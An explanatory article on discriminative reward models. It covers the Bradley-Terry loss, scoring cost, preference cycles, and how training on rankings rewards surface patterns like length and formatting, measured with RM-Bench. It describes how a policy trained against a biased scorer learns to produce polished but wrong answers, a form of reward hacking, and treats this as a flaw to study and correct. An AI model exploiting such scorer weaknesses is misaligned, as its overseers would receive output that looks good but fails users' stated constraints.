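# Discriminative preference models: why they are cheap to run, and why they struggle with global meaning and logical constraints

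## Preference models and the two ways they judge a response

A preference model, or reward model, is trained to score or rank responses as people or a correctness check would. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy for human preference that works as a text classifier. The discriminative reward model, an older design that takes less compute to run, fits this description fairly well. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. A newer design, the generative judge, outputs its judgment as text, often after a written analysis.

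Producing the number takes far less computation than producing the analysis. The number may also fail to reflect certain faults, such as a total that is too high or a last paragraph that contradicts the first. There is some dispute about how far this is true, and why.

### Why train a scorer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called it "prohibitively expensive" for people to grade every response when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and tested an alternative on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and trains against a predicted reward. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network predicts the reward by fitting a reward function to all the choices so far. The person compares clips rather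 than grading them because, in some domains, people find comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. This method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to instructions in ordinary language. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one), so ranking is a quick way to collect them. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The trained model, with 6 billion parameters, then scored the policy's output in 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, each consisting of one prompt and one response. The contractors could hardly have graded that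 many responses, and they would have had to grade new ones for every training run.

The number of scores needed has not fallen since. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its open model, describes a batch of 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 responses to judge.

Some tasks need no learned scorer, because a program can run unit tests on code or compare an answer in mathematics with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks require a reference answer or an exact specification, and that many give feedback only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. Developers therefore tend to combine methods. The training system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, a model-based verifier for science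 and mathematics, and a learned preference judge for tasks whose results no one can verify mechanically. For this last group, a good response has to be useful and readable and also meet any conditions the user mentioned.

### A dinner plan for sixty dollars

Suppose a user asks for a dinner plan that costs at most 60 dollars. Response A is polished, with a warm introduction and an appetising sentence about each of its six dishes. It lists their prices as 14, 9, 11, 8, 12 and 9 dollars, which add up to 63. Response B is a plain list of dishes that cost 58 dollars in total.

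Every line of A looks fine. Each price is plausible for its dish, and the running total after five dishes is only 54. A reader can find the fault only by adding all six prices and comparing the sum with a number in the prompt.

The budget is a logical constraint, meaning a condition that a response either meets or breaks. Other examples are a required count, a fixed order of steps, and the validity of an inference. Global consistency is a looser notion. It means agreement among distant parts of a response, or between the whole response and the request. Response A also lacks global consistency, because the plan as a whole does not fit what the user asked for. If A ended with a claim that everything stays within budget, it would contradict itself as well. A response can be globally inconsistent without breaking any stated rule, as when a character in a story dies in the second chapter and is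 alive in the fifth.

A ten-line program could add the six prices, but someone would have to know in advance that this prompt contains a budget, extract the prices from the prose, and still decide whether B's dishes make a decent dinner. Reward models are meant for requests like this one, which no one has written a checker for.

The harm a scorer does by ranking A above B depends on how its scores are used. Liu and colleagues sort the uses of reward models by the stage at which they are applied. When the policy answers a user, the scorer can choose among several attempts. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the policy produces N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If it keeps A, the user receives a menu that costs too much, but the error affects only that answer. The scorer can also filter training data. Response A then enters the data for the next model, perhaps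 as the "better" half of a preference pair, and the error spreads to any model trained on that data.

In reinforcement learning, the scores directly shape the policy. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes the scores for a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each and divides by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *RRC*, 2026). If the group contains only A and B, with scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so A receives +1 and B receives −1. Training then makes menus like A more likely and menus like B less likely. If the scorer makes the same mistake on similar prompts, thousands of updates reinforce it, and the policy gets steadily better at writing appealing menus that cost too much.

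### A number or a verdict in words

Both kinds of reward model usually start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. Its final layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. To build a discriminative reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear projection, a weighted sum that produces a single number. The backbone processes the prompt and response as one string, and the projection turns its final internal state into a score. This takes one forward pass, meaning one run through all the layers. The usual training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. For the dinner plans, the entire output would be something like 2.1 and 1.4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the reward model "a pure System 1 component", after the psychologists' term for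 fast, intuitive judgement.

A generative judge keeps the layer that predicts tokens. It takes a written instruction, the prompt and the responses as input, and outputs a label such as "A" or "B". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes "Answer-Only" judges, which produce the label immediately, from "Thinking" judges. Developers can still get a numerical score from an Answer-Only judge, because the model assigns a probability to every possible label. One format in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, prompts the model to say whether a response is good and uses the log-probability of "YES" as the score.

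A "Thinking" judge, or reasoning judge, writes out an analysis, called a chain of thought, before its verdict. For the dinner plans, it could list A's six prices, add them up, compare 63 with 60 and choose B. But the format doesn't guarantee this check, and the judge could instead write a fluent paragraph about A's seasonal ingredients and choose A.

The two designs overlap. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) divide generative models into those that use the probability of a verdict token and those that write a critique. Liu and colleagues describe models that write an analysis and then derive the reward from the probability of "Yes" or "No". They also mention a hybrid with two output layers, one for the critique and one for a scalar score. An answer-only judge also resembles a discriminative model, since it can produce a one-token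 label in a single forward pass.

Preference models also differ in how many responses they judge at once. Pointwise judging scores each response alone, and pairwise judging compares two. Although discriminative models are trained on pairs, they normally work pointwise in use, so one response's score does not depend on another response. Generative judges can work pointwise, pairwise or on larger sets. *RMGAP* includes one that scores a single response from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, and another that ranks four responses together.

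Pairwise reasoning judges are common in recent large training runs. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method, while *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference.

Pairwise judging also has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among sixteen responses takes 120 comparisons, so the developers of Nemotron 3 Nano arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with its neighbours. The order of the two responses can also affect the verdict, so they placed each response in both positions to offset this. Comparing responses side by side doesn't help much with checking a budget, either. It makes it easier to see that A is more polished than B, but to find A's fault, the judge still has to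 add up A's figures and compare the total with the budget in the prompt.

### The claim and its possible causes

Wang and colleagues describe a "paradigm shift" from discriminative to generative reward models. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) write that discriminative methods are efficient and work well with the usual training algorithms, "but they can rely on surface patterns and miss global semantic relations". A surface pattern is a feature such as length, formatting or tone that correlates with good responses in the data without making them good. In the dinner example, A's polish is a surface pattern, and the relation between its six prices and the budget is the kind of relation that, according to this criticism, the model can miss.

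The claim is hedged with "can" and appears in a survey of earlier work, with no citation for that half of the sentence. The paper is about image editing, where the distant parts that must agree are regions of a picture. Its introduction more specifically lists numerical relations among the things that discriminative models handle poorly. A sum of prices is a numerical relation, so extending the claim to text is natural, but the extension needs evidence from text.

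A model that ranks A above B might do so for quite different reasons, and each reason calls for a different repair.

Yang and colleagues mostly blame the training signal. A preference label records which response won but not why. If a contractor picks B because A goes over budget, the training example records only that B won. The model can fit that example by wrongly learning that plain lists beat long menus. Pan and colleagues also worry that training the backbone to produce a score, which is a different task from predicting the next token, can distort what it learned before. If the signal is at fault, richer supervision should help even when the finished model still outputs only a number. *Joint Reward Modeling* adds written explanations during training for this reason.

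The fault could also lie in the data. Perhaps few preference pairs depend on a sum, while many favour the more polished response. Polish then predicts the label well, and training on those pairs rewards any model, including a generative judge, for relying on it. The labels themselves may also be wrong, since a contractor in a hurry may not add up six prices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement is presumably a matter of taste, but some may be oversight, so a model that prefers A could be accurately predicting the choices of people who did not check. If the data is at fault, the fix is better pairs, such as two equally polished menus of which only one fits the budget.

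The remaining possible cause is the single forward pass. A discriminative model has a fixed number of layers in which to find the prices, add them and compare the total with the limit, and it cannot write down subtotals. Wang and colleagues argue that discriminative models do not use the backbone's capacity for explicit chain of thought, and they call this "capability gap" a fundamental barrier. A modern backbone may well be able to add six small prices in one pass, but it might not be able to add sixty scattered over several pages. If the limit is computation, better labels and better pairs will not remove it, and the judge needs more steps.

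These causes can act together, and comparing a discriminative model with a reasoning judge does not separate them, because the two differ in output layer, training objective, computation per verdict and often training data. Comparing an answer-only judge with a reasoning judge comes closer to isolating the effect of the written analysis, but the analysis is rarely the only difference. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the answer-only judges learned from examples of correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The paper describes the result as a comparison of two practical training pipelines, which leaves the causal effect of reasoning open.

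## How one pass over the text becomes a score

To score the two dinner plans, a discriminative model reads the user's request followed by response A as one string, and the same request followed by response B as another.

### From text to number

Software cuts each string into tokens, and the backbone turns every token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer updates every vector, first through attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a small network that transforms each vector separately. Most current backbones generate text from left to right, so a position can draw only on what comes before it. The vector at A's first price, 14 dollars, cannot contain anything about the five prices that follow. Only the vector at the last token can reflect the entire request and response, so the model computes the score from that vector. Lambert's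 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code for this step, which has to skip the padding added to shorter texts in a batch.

The new output layer, often called the scalar head, computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the last token's vector after the final layer (its hidden state), w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries, so the head has only 4,097 parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, built a reward model this way from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 103,000 preference pairs.

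The head only computes a single weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers it receives from the backbone. For A's score to fall because 63 exceeds 60, the backbone must already have computed that comparison and stored the result in those numbers, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

Some reward models apply the head at more than one position. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Both can compute all their scores in one pass.

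### What the loss teaches

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Lambert shows that writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

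The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the dinner example, A scored 2.1 and B scored 1.4. Suppose the contractor added up the prices and chose B. The difference is 1.4 − 2.1 = −0.7, so the model gives B a 33% chance of winning, and the loss is 1.10. Training then changes the parameters to raise B's score and lower A's. The size of the change depends on a weight, 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. Here the weight is 0.67.

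| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 5 points carries about a hundredth of the weight of the dinner pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this "implicit hard-example mining", since training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong or nearly wrong. But the weight doesn't depend on how the model reached its margin. If B beats some other over-budget menu by 5 points merely because B is shorter, training on that pair barely changes the model, and its scores can still fail to reflect the budget.

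When annotators also report how much better the winner is, developers can keep such pairs contributing to training for longer by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the sigmoid. With a margin of 3, a pair that the model already separates by 3 points has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 and, according to Lambert, removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

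The size of an update depends on both the gradient weight and the distance between the two responses' hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for the scalar head, the size is exactly the product of the two. For the backbone, a similar product sets an upper limit, provided that the backbone responds smoothly to small changes. So when two responses have nearly the same hidden state, the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks them wrongly.

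This is a problem when the responses are menus. Suppose a copy of response A differs only in the price of the first dish, which is 9 dollars instead of 14, so that the total drops to 58. The hidden states of the two responses are likely to be close together, so this pair would produce a much smaller update than a recipe paired with a refusal would for the same ranking error.

Xie and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by grouping pairs with nearly equal score differences, and found that gradients within each group still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts preference pairs into categories, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs consist of a correct solution and one with a single decisive mistake.

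The remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. The tests used two small backbones (2 and 3 billion parameters) and two datasets. Across the four combinations, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points, while the average over all categories rose by less than 2. Results were mixed on precise instructions, the closest thing in these tests to a budget. Accuracy rose from 24% to 32% on the relevant part of RewardBench-2, a harder successor to RewardBench, but stayed at about 55% on another benchmark's set. Since NormBT adds no computation when the model scores a response, the training rule seems to account for some of the trouble with fine distinctions. Most of the errors on precise instructions remain, at least in models this small.

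The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.1 and 101.4 would fit the data as well as 2.1 and 1.4. Because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, the model can also add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without penalty. A menu that scores 2.1 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.8, and neither number is a probability that the response is good. These offsets don't affect GRPO, which subtracts the mean score for each prompt, but they can cause errors when someone filters a mixed dataset with a single cut-off.

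### Why a pass costs so little

Scoring is fast mainly because the whole text exists before the model starts, so a graphics processor can work on all its tokens at once, layer by layer. A model that generates text has to run once for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. A discriminative model avoids these repeated runs because it generates no text. In comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, generative judges needed anything from about five times the running time to about a thousand times the output tokens.

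A rough count of the arithmetic is easy to make. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens therefore performs about

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations

The attention step adds a few percent at this length and more for longer texts, because its number of operations grows with the square of the length. On a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the pass takes about 0.04 seconds.

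An 8-billion-parameter policy that reads a 200-token prompt and writes an 800-token response performs about as many operations as the reward model that scores the result. The policy takes far longer, though, because it has to generate the response one token at a time. The reward model saves time and uses the hardware more fully, which a count of operations alone doesn't show.

The total compute depends on how often the surrounding algorithm calls the scorer. Liu and colleagues give the formulas below for the common cases, where C is the compute needed for one scoring call. The examples use the 1.6 × 10¹³ operations from above.

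| Use | Total scoring cost | Example | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N × C | 16 responses | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tree search | V × C, for V scored partial responses | 4 branches, 10 steps deep | at most 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Online reinforcement learning | I × Q × K × C, for I updates with Q prompts and K responses each | 1,000 updates, 128 prompts, 16 responses | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Best-of-N also requires generating the N responses, so its total compute is N × (compute to generate one response + C). In tree search, the policy generates a response in steps, and the scorer is run on partial responses so that its scores determine which ones to continue. Beam search, which keeps the B best candidates at each of D steps, calls the scorer about B × D times. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through repeated simulations, calls it about U × A times for U simulations that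 each add A continuations.

The last row of the table uses the batch size of Nemotron 3 Nano, which requires about two million passes. These would take 23 hours on the single processor assumed above, or 14 minutes on a hundred such processors. A judge that took a hundred times as long would need almost a day on the same hundred processors.

Scoring a response step by step can also use more compute than necessary. A judge that starts afresh after each step reprocesses the prompt and all earlier steps. With a 200-token prompt and ten 80-token steps, it processes 6,400 tokens in total, while a model that produces all ten scores in one pass processes 1,000.

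A response's score does not depend on the competing responses, so developers can compute it once and store it. Scoring sixteen responses takes sixteen passes, and adding a seventeenth takes one more. A model that reads responses in pairs would have to compare the seventeenth with each of the other sixteen. In general, scoring K responses takes work proportional to K, while comparing all of them in pairs takes work proportional to K² (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*).

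Running a reward model also takes resources that the count of passes leaves out. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, and the training system has to coordinate it with the policy. Liu and colleagues note that this coordination can slow the whole system even when the reward model is small. Stored scores also become outdated whenever developers retrain the reward model, which they may have to do when the policy's responses drift away from the original training data.

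### What a single number leaves out

If a menu scores 1.4, the score alone doesn't reveal whether the menu is over budget or dull. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "scalar collapse" and suggests putting several heads on one backbone, with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. An extra head takes little computation, since on Llama-3.1-8B it adds only 4,097 parameters and uses the same pass, but each quality needs its own labels. These detailed labels may also improve the overall score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues mathematically that accurate scores for individual responses lead to accurate predictions about pairs.

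Reinforcement learning usually adds the separate scores together, which loses the information about which quality failed. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by comparing responses within a group along each of several dimensions before combining the results. However, those dimensions are learned from preference data, and none is guaranteed to correspond to a requirement such as "keeps to the budget".

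Two equal scores express a tie, but the standard loss has no label for one, and developers often discard tied pairs, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did for their 103,000. In practice, two equally good menus will get slightly different scores, perhaps 1.42 and 1.39. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation turns these into +1 and −1, the same values it gave to 2.1 and 1.4, so a meaningless gap affects the policy as strongly as a real one. The model also cannot distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one that splits people evenly into two firm camps, since it predicts a probability of one half for both.

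A cycle is something that no set of scores can express at all. Imagine three menus and three people. One person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Nobody is being inconsistent. Yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put the contradiction in one line. To predict a probability of 2/3, the model needs a score difference of log 2, so it would need

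(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08

but the left side is always 0, because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

Training does not stop or report an error when this happens. In this symmetrical example, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for each pair and loses the pattern. The result can be worse in less symmetrical cases. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, and that when they do not, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought. Preferences can also meet this condition without reflecting quality, as a consistent preference for familiar formats or polished menus would.

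### A limit of the output or of the computation

It would be easy to blame the cycle problem on the single pass, but a small change to the output layer removes it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the scalar head of a Bradley-Terry model with one that produces a short vector for each response. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, and the preference score for i over j is

s(i, j) = v₁(i) × v₂(j) − v₂(i) × v₁(j)

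If the vector's second entry is the same constant for every response, the comparison reduces to a scaled difference of two scores, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Letting both entries vary makes cyclic preferences possible. For example, if three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. On data with cyclic preferences, the new model was almost always right, while the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The vector comes from the same final hidden state, so K responses still need only K passes.

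Changing the head cannot restore information missing from the hidden state. If the backbone gives the 63-dollar menu and its corrected 58-dollar copy the same final vector, any head will produce the same output for both, whether that output is one number or fifty.

Dong and colleagues separate these two kinds of error by splitting the avoidable part of a reward model's loss into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from differences that the hidden state fails to preserve, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit. A richer hidden state reduces the embedding loss, but it can increase the agreement cost, because the model distinguishes more responses and may expose more preference cycles among them. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the sum of the two was often lowest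 at an intermediate level of detail.

Those are largely matters of taste, where disagreement is normal. With a budget, people may disagree about how much an extra three dollars matters, but not about whether 63 is more than 60. If everyone who checks the sum prefers the cheaper menu, the preferences contain no cycle, and a single number can rank the two menus correctly by being higher for the one that costs 58 dollars. So when a discriminative model gets this pair wrong, it is because the hidden state does not contain the result of the addition or because training has not taught the head to use it, not because the output is a single number.

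## How training on rankings rewards surface patterns

Preference labels don't include the reason for a choice, so training can easily fail to teach the head to use a menu's total, even when the backbone has computed it. Any feature that is more common in winners than in losers can lower the Bradley-Terry loss, even if no annotator cared about it.

### What length is worth to the loss

Length is the usual example of a surface pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues showing that the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. If the rate is 60%, a model that can detect only which response is longer minimizes its loss by giving the longer one a 60% chance of winning, which takes a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Its average loss is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing.

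That looks like a poor return, but arithmetic may pay even less. Suppose that 2 pairs in every 100 depend on a sum. A model that checks those sums perfectly and guesses on all other pairs has an average loss of 0.679. Sums would have to decide about 3 pairs in 100 before checking them lowered the loss as much as measuring length does. (The 2 is invented, and a dataset full of budgets and timetables would give a different answer.)

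Length is probably also easier to learn than a budget check, because some surface features are already represented in the model's internal state, where the head can use them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe a 2026 study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases in five trained reward models, including biases towards length, flattery and the style of particular models. Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases by projecting certain directions out of the model's internal state. The head computes a weighted sum of that state, so it can pick up a feature that lies along one direction.

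Ranking responses by score then exaggerates a mild tendency in the data. The longer response wins six comparisons in ten, but a model that could judge only by length would score it higher every time. The score gap is only 0.41, but best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and GRPO rescales the gap. Real reward models can use more than length, but Singhal and colleagues still found that training turned the slight imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and score.

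Longer answers are often better, and a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a trained model depends on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for dependence in BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers trained to label whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In their training data, the word "never" is correlated with contradiction. A language model edited each such pattern out of the text while keeping the meaning, and the researchers checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six, although both had trained on the same examples. Testing whether a reward model relies on style therefore requires changing the style while keeping the content the same.

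### Setting style against correctness

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, does this for 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect response. In chat, the incorrect response contains planted factual errors. Unit tests identify the correct response in code, and known answers do so in mathematics. A language model then rewrites the responses so that each has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with headings and lists.

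The correct and incorrect responses each come in three styles, which makes nine pairings. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the Hard split. The dinner plans would make a Hard pair because the menu that breaks the budget is the polished one. A scorer that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits.

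Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained an ordinary reward model on 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection. They built it on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Its accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. The Hard result is below the 50% expected from guessing. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 88.7% on Easy pairs to 21.4% on Hard pairs, where the model scored a well-formatted wrong solution above a plainer correct one almost four times in five.

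A larger backbone barely helped. On the same pairs, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 41.5% on Hard and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 44.3%. If the bias came mainly from limited capacity, thirteen times as many parameters should have raised the score more.

The 9-billion-parameter model still made many errors on the Normal split, where the two responses had matching styles. It was right on 60.6% of mathematics pairs and 52.2% of code pairs, the latter close to chance. Style can explain the fall in accuracy from 70.6% to 42.4%, but not the 29% of pairs that the model got wrong when the styles matched.

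### Changing the weight of each pair

If the bias comes from the data, changing the data should change the bias. *Patterning in Practice* keeps the same pairs and changes how much each one counts. The method starts from the finished reward model and samples many slightly altered copies of its parameters. From copy to copy, the loss on any one training pair goes up and down, and so does the loss on each split of RM-Bench. If the two tend to rise and fall together, then giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on that split. The researchers estimate this relation for every pair and every split, and collect the results in a matrix χ. They then choose the changes they want in the three losses, dμ, and work backwards:

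weight of pair j = 1 + α × (χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, which gives the smallest set of weight changes that should produce dμ, and α sets the strength. The target was a higher loss on Easy, a slightly lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs before retraining.

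A cruder scheme set the weights from the difference in word count alone, so a pair counted less the longer its winner was relative to its loser. The results below come from a single run of each, with accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 serves as a check on preferences in general.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Reweighted by the matrix method | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
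| Reweighted by length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only scheme overcorrected, producing a model that favored shorter responses. This model did worse when the correct response was the longer one, and it scored 9 points lower on RewardBench 2. A milder version might have done better, according to the paper. The matrix method's weights correlated only weakly with length (−0.23). Over five runs, it raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. Some drop on Easy was intended, because a model that stops using style can no longer benefit from it when it favors the correct response.

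Neither scheme improved Normal accuracy. In chat, where the model could often detect the planted errors when styles matched, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. In code, it rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%. The model could probably barely identify the correct program to begin with, so removing its reliance on style barely helped.

Training away a preference for length can also reduce accuracy, because the longer response is sometimes better. Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to answer rather than refuse. On the Easy version of these prompts, the method lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had lowered the weights of these pairs, even though the longer response deserved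 to win. Resetting the weights to 1 brought accuracy back up to 83.0% and preserved the gain on the Hard version.

A finer target, with separate losses for each subject area, kept nearly all of that accuracy. It scored 10.2 points higher on Hard, 5.6 points lower on Easy, and 4.3 points lower on RewardBench 2.

The weights also worked on other Gemma models without being re-estimated, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 on the largest. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points. Which pairs teach the bias therefore seems to depend partly on the backbone, which agrees with the difference between BERT and RoBERTa. The evaluation also has a weakness, because the same benchmark defined the target and measured success, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

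Training on new data can raise scores more than reweighting existing data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce scores for two Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier one got 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. Its successor, trained with a preference set of 40 million pairs, got 96.9% and 93.5%. The models may differ in more than their data, so the new data may not account for the whole gain. Still, this is the only change described here that moved the Normal score by more than a few points.

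### Whether the score depends on the question

A scorer that relies on style could rank responses without using the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated this by deleting the question from the input to mathematics reward models. These models had learned from labels of right and wrong instead of preferences, but neither kind of label includes the reason for the judgment.

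The experiment used 32 worked solutions for each question and measured how much each score changed when the input was altered. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution or everything but the final answer. Substituting a different question changed them more than deleting it did. Of the three changes to the question, replacing its numbers with random ones had the largest effect, especially on school-level word problems.

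They also used the reward models, given the altered input, to select among several solutions. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, over four sets of mathematics problems.

| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, a single solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
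| Question, second half of the solution | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question, first half of the solution | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 64.7 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and that the role of understanding the problem "is overstated". The first claim seems better supported than the second. Giving the reward models a wrong question did far more harm than removing the question, which would not happen if their scores did not depend on it. A worked solution also repeats much of the problem, including most of the numbers, so a reward model can often score it without the original question. Even so, the loss from removing the question was not always small. With the Llama policy, the reward model had added 10.4 points to the accuracy of a single solution, and 3.0 of those points were lost when the question was removed.

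Mathematics is easier to score without the prompt than menu planning is. A menu need not mention the sixty-dollar limit, and a scorer that doesn't see the prompt can't know the limit exists. The models' sensitivity to changed numbers is encouraging because it means they detected some mismatches between distant parts of the text. But it doesn't show that they would rank two menus correctly, because these tests paired every solution to a question with the same altered numbers.

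A training method from 2026 tries to tie the score more closely to the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response which answers its prompt should make it possible to guess the prompt. They train a small decoder to reconstruct an internal representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. Each of its 20,000 training prompts comes with four responses by different writers, so that their styles vary while the request stays the same. The error e of the reconstruction then enters the loss for the reward model:

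loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × (e(chosen) − e(rejected)))

When the winner fits the prompt better, its error is lower and the extra term is negative. If the scores already separate the pair by 1 point and the extra term is −1, the pair's gradient weight is 0.50 instead of 0.27, so the model keeps learning from it for longer. Pairs whose winner fits the prompt worse get less weight.

With this term, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder was good at ignoring style, giving the original response a lower error than a restyled version 87.7% of the time, but it was close to chance at telling winners from losers. The signal therefore reflects whether a response is on topic, which limits its use. A refusal of a harmful request looks off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the term off when the winner's error exceeds the loser's by too much. Both dinner plans are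 on topic, and if A adds a cheerful line about keeping within sixty dollars, its prompt may even be easier to guess than B's.

### Rewriting the winner

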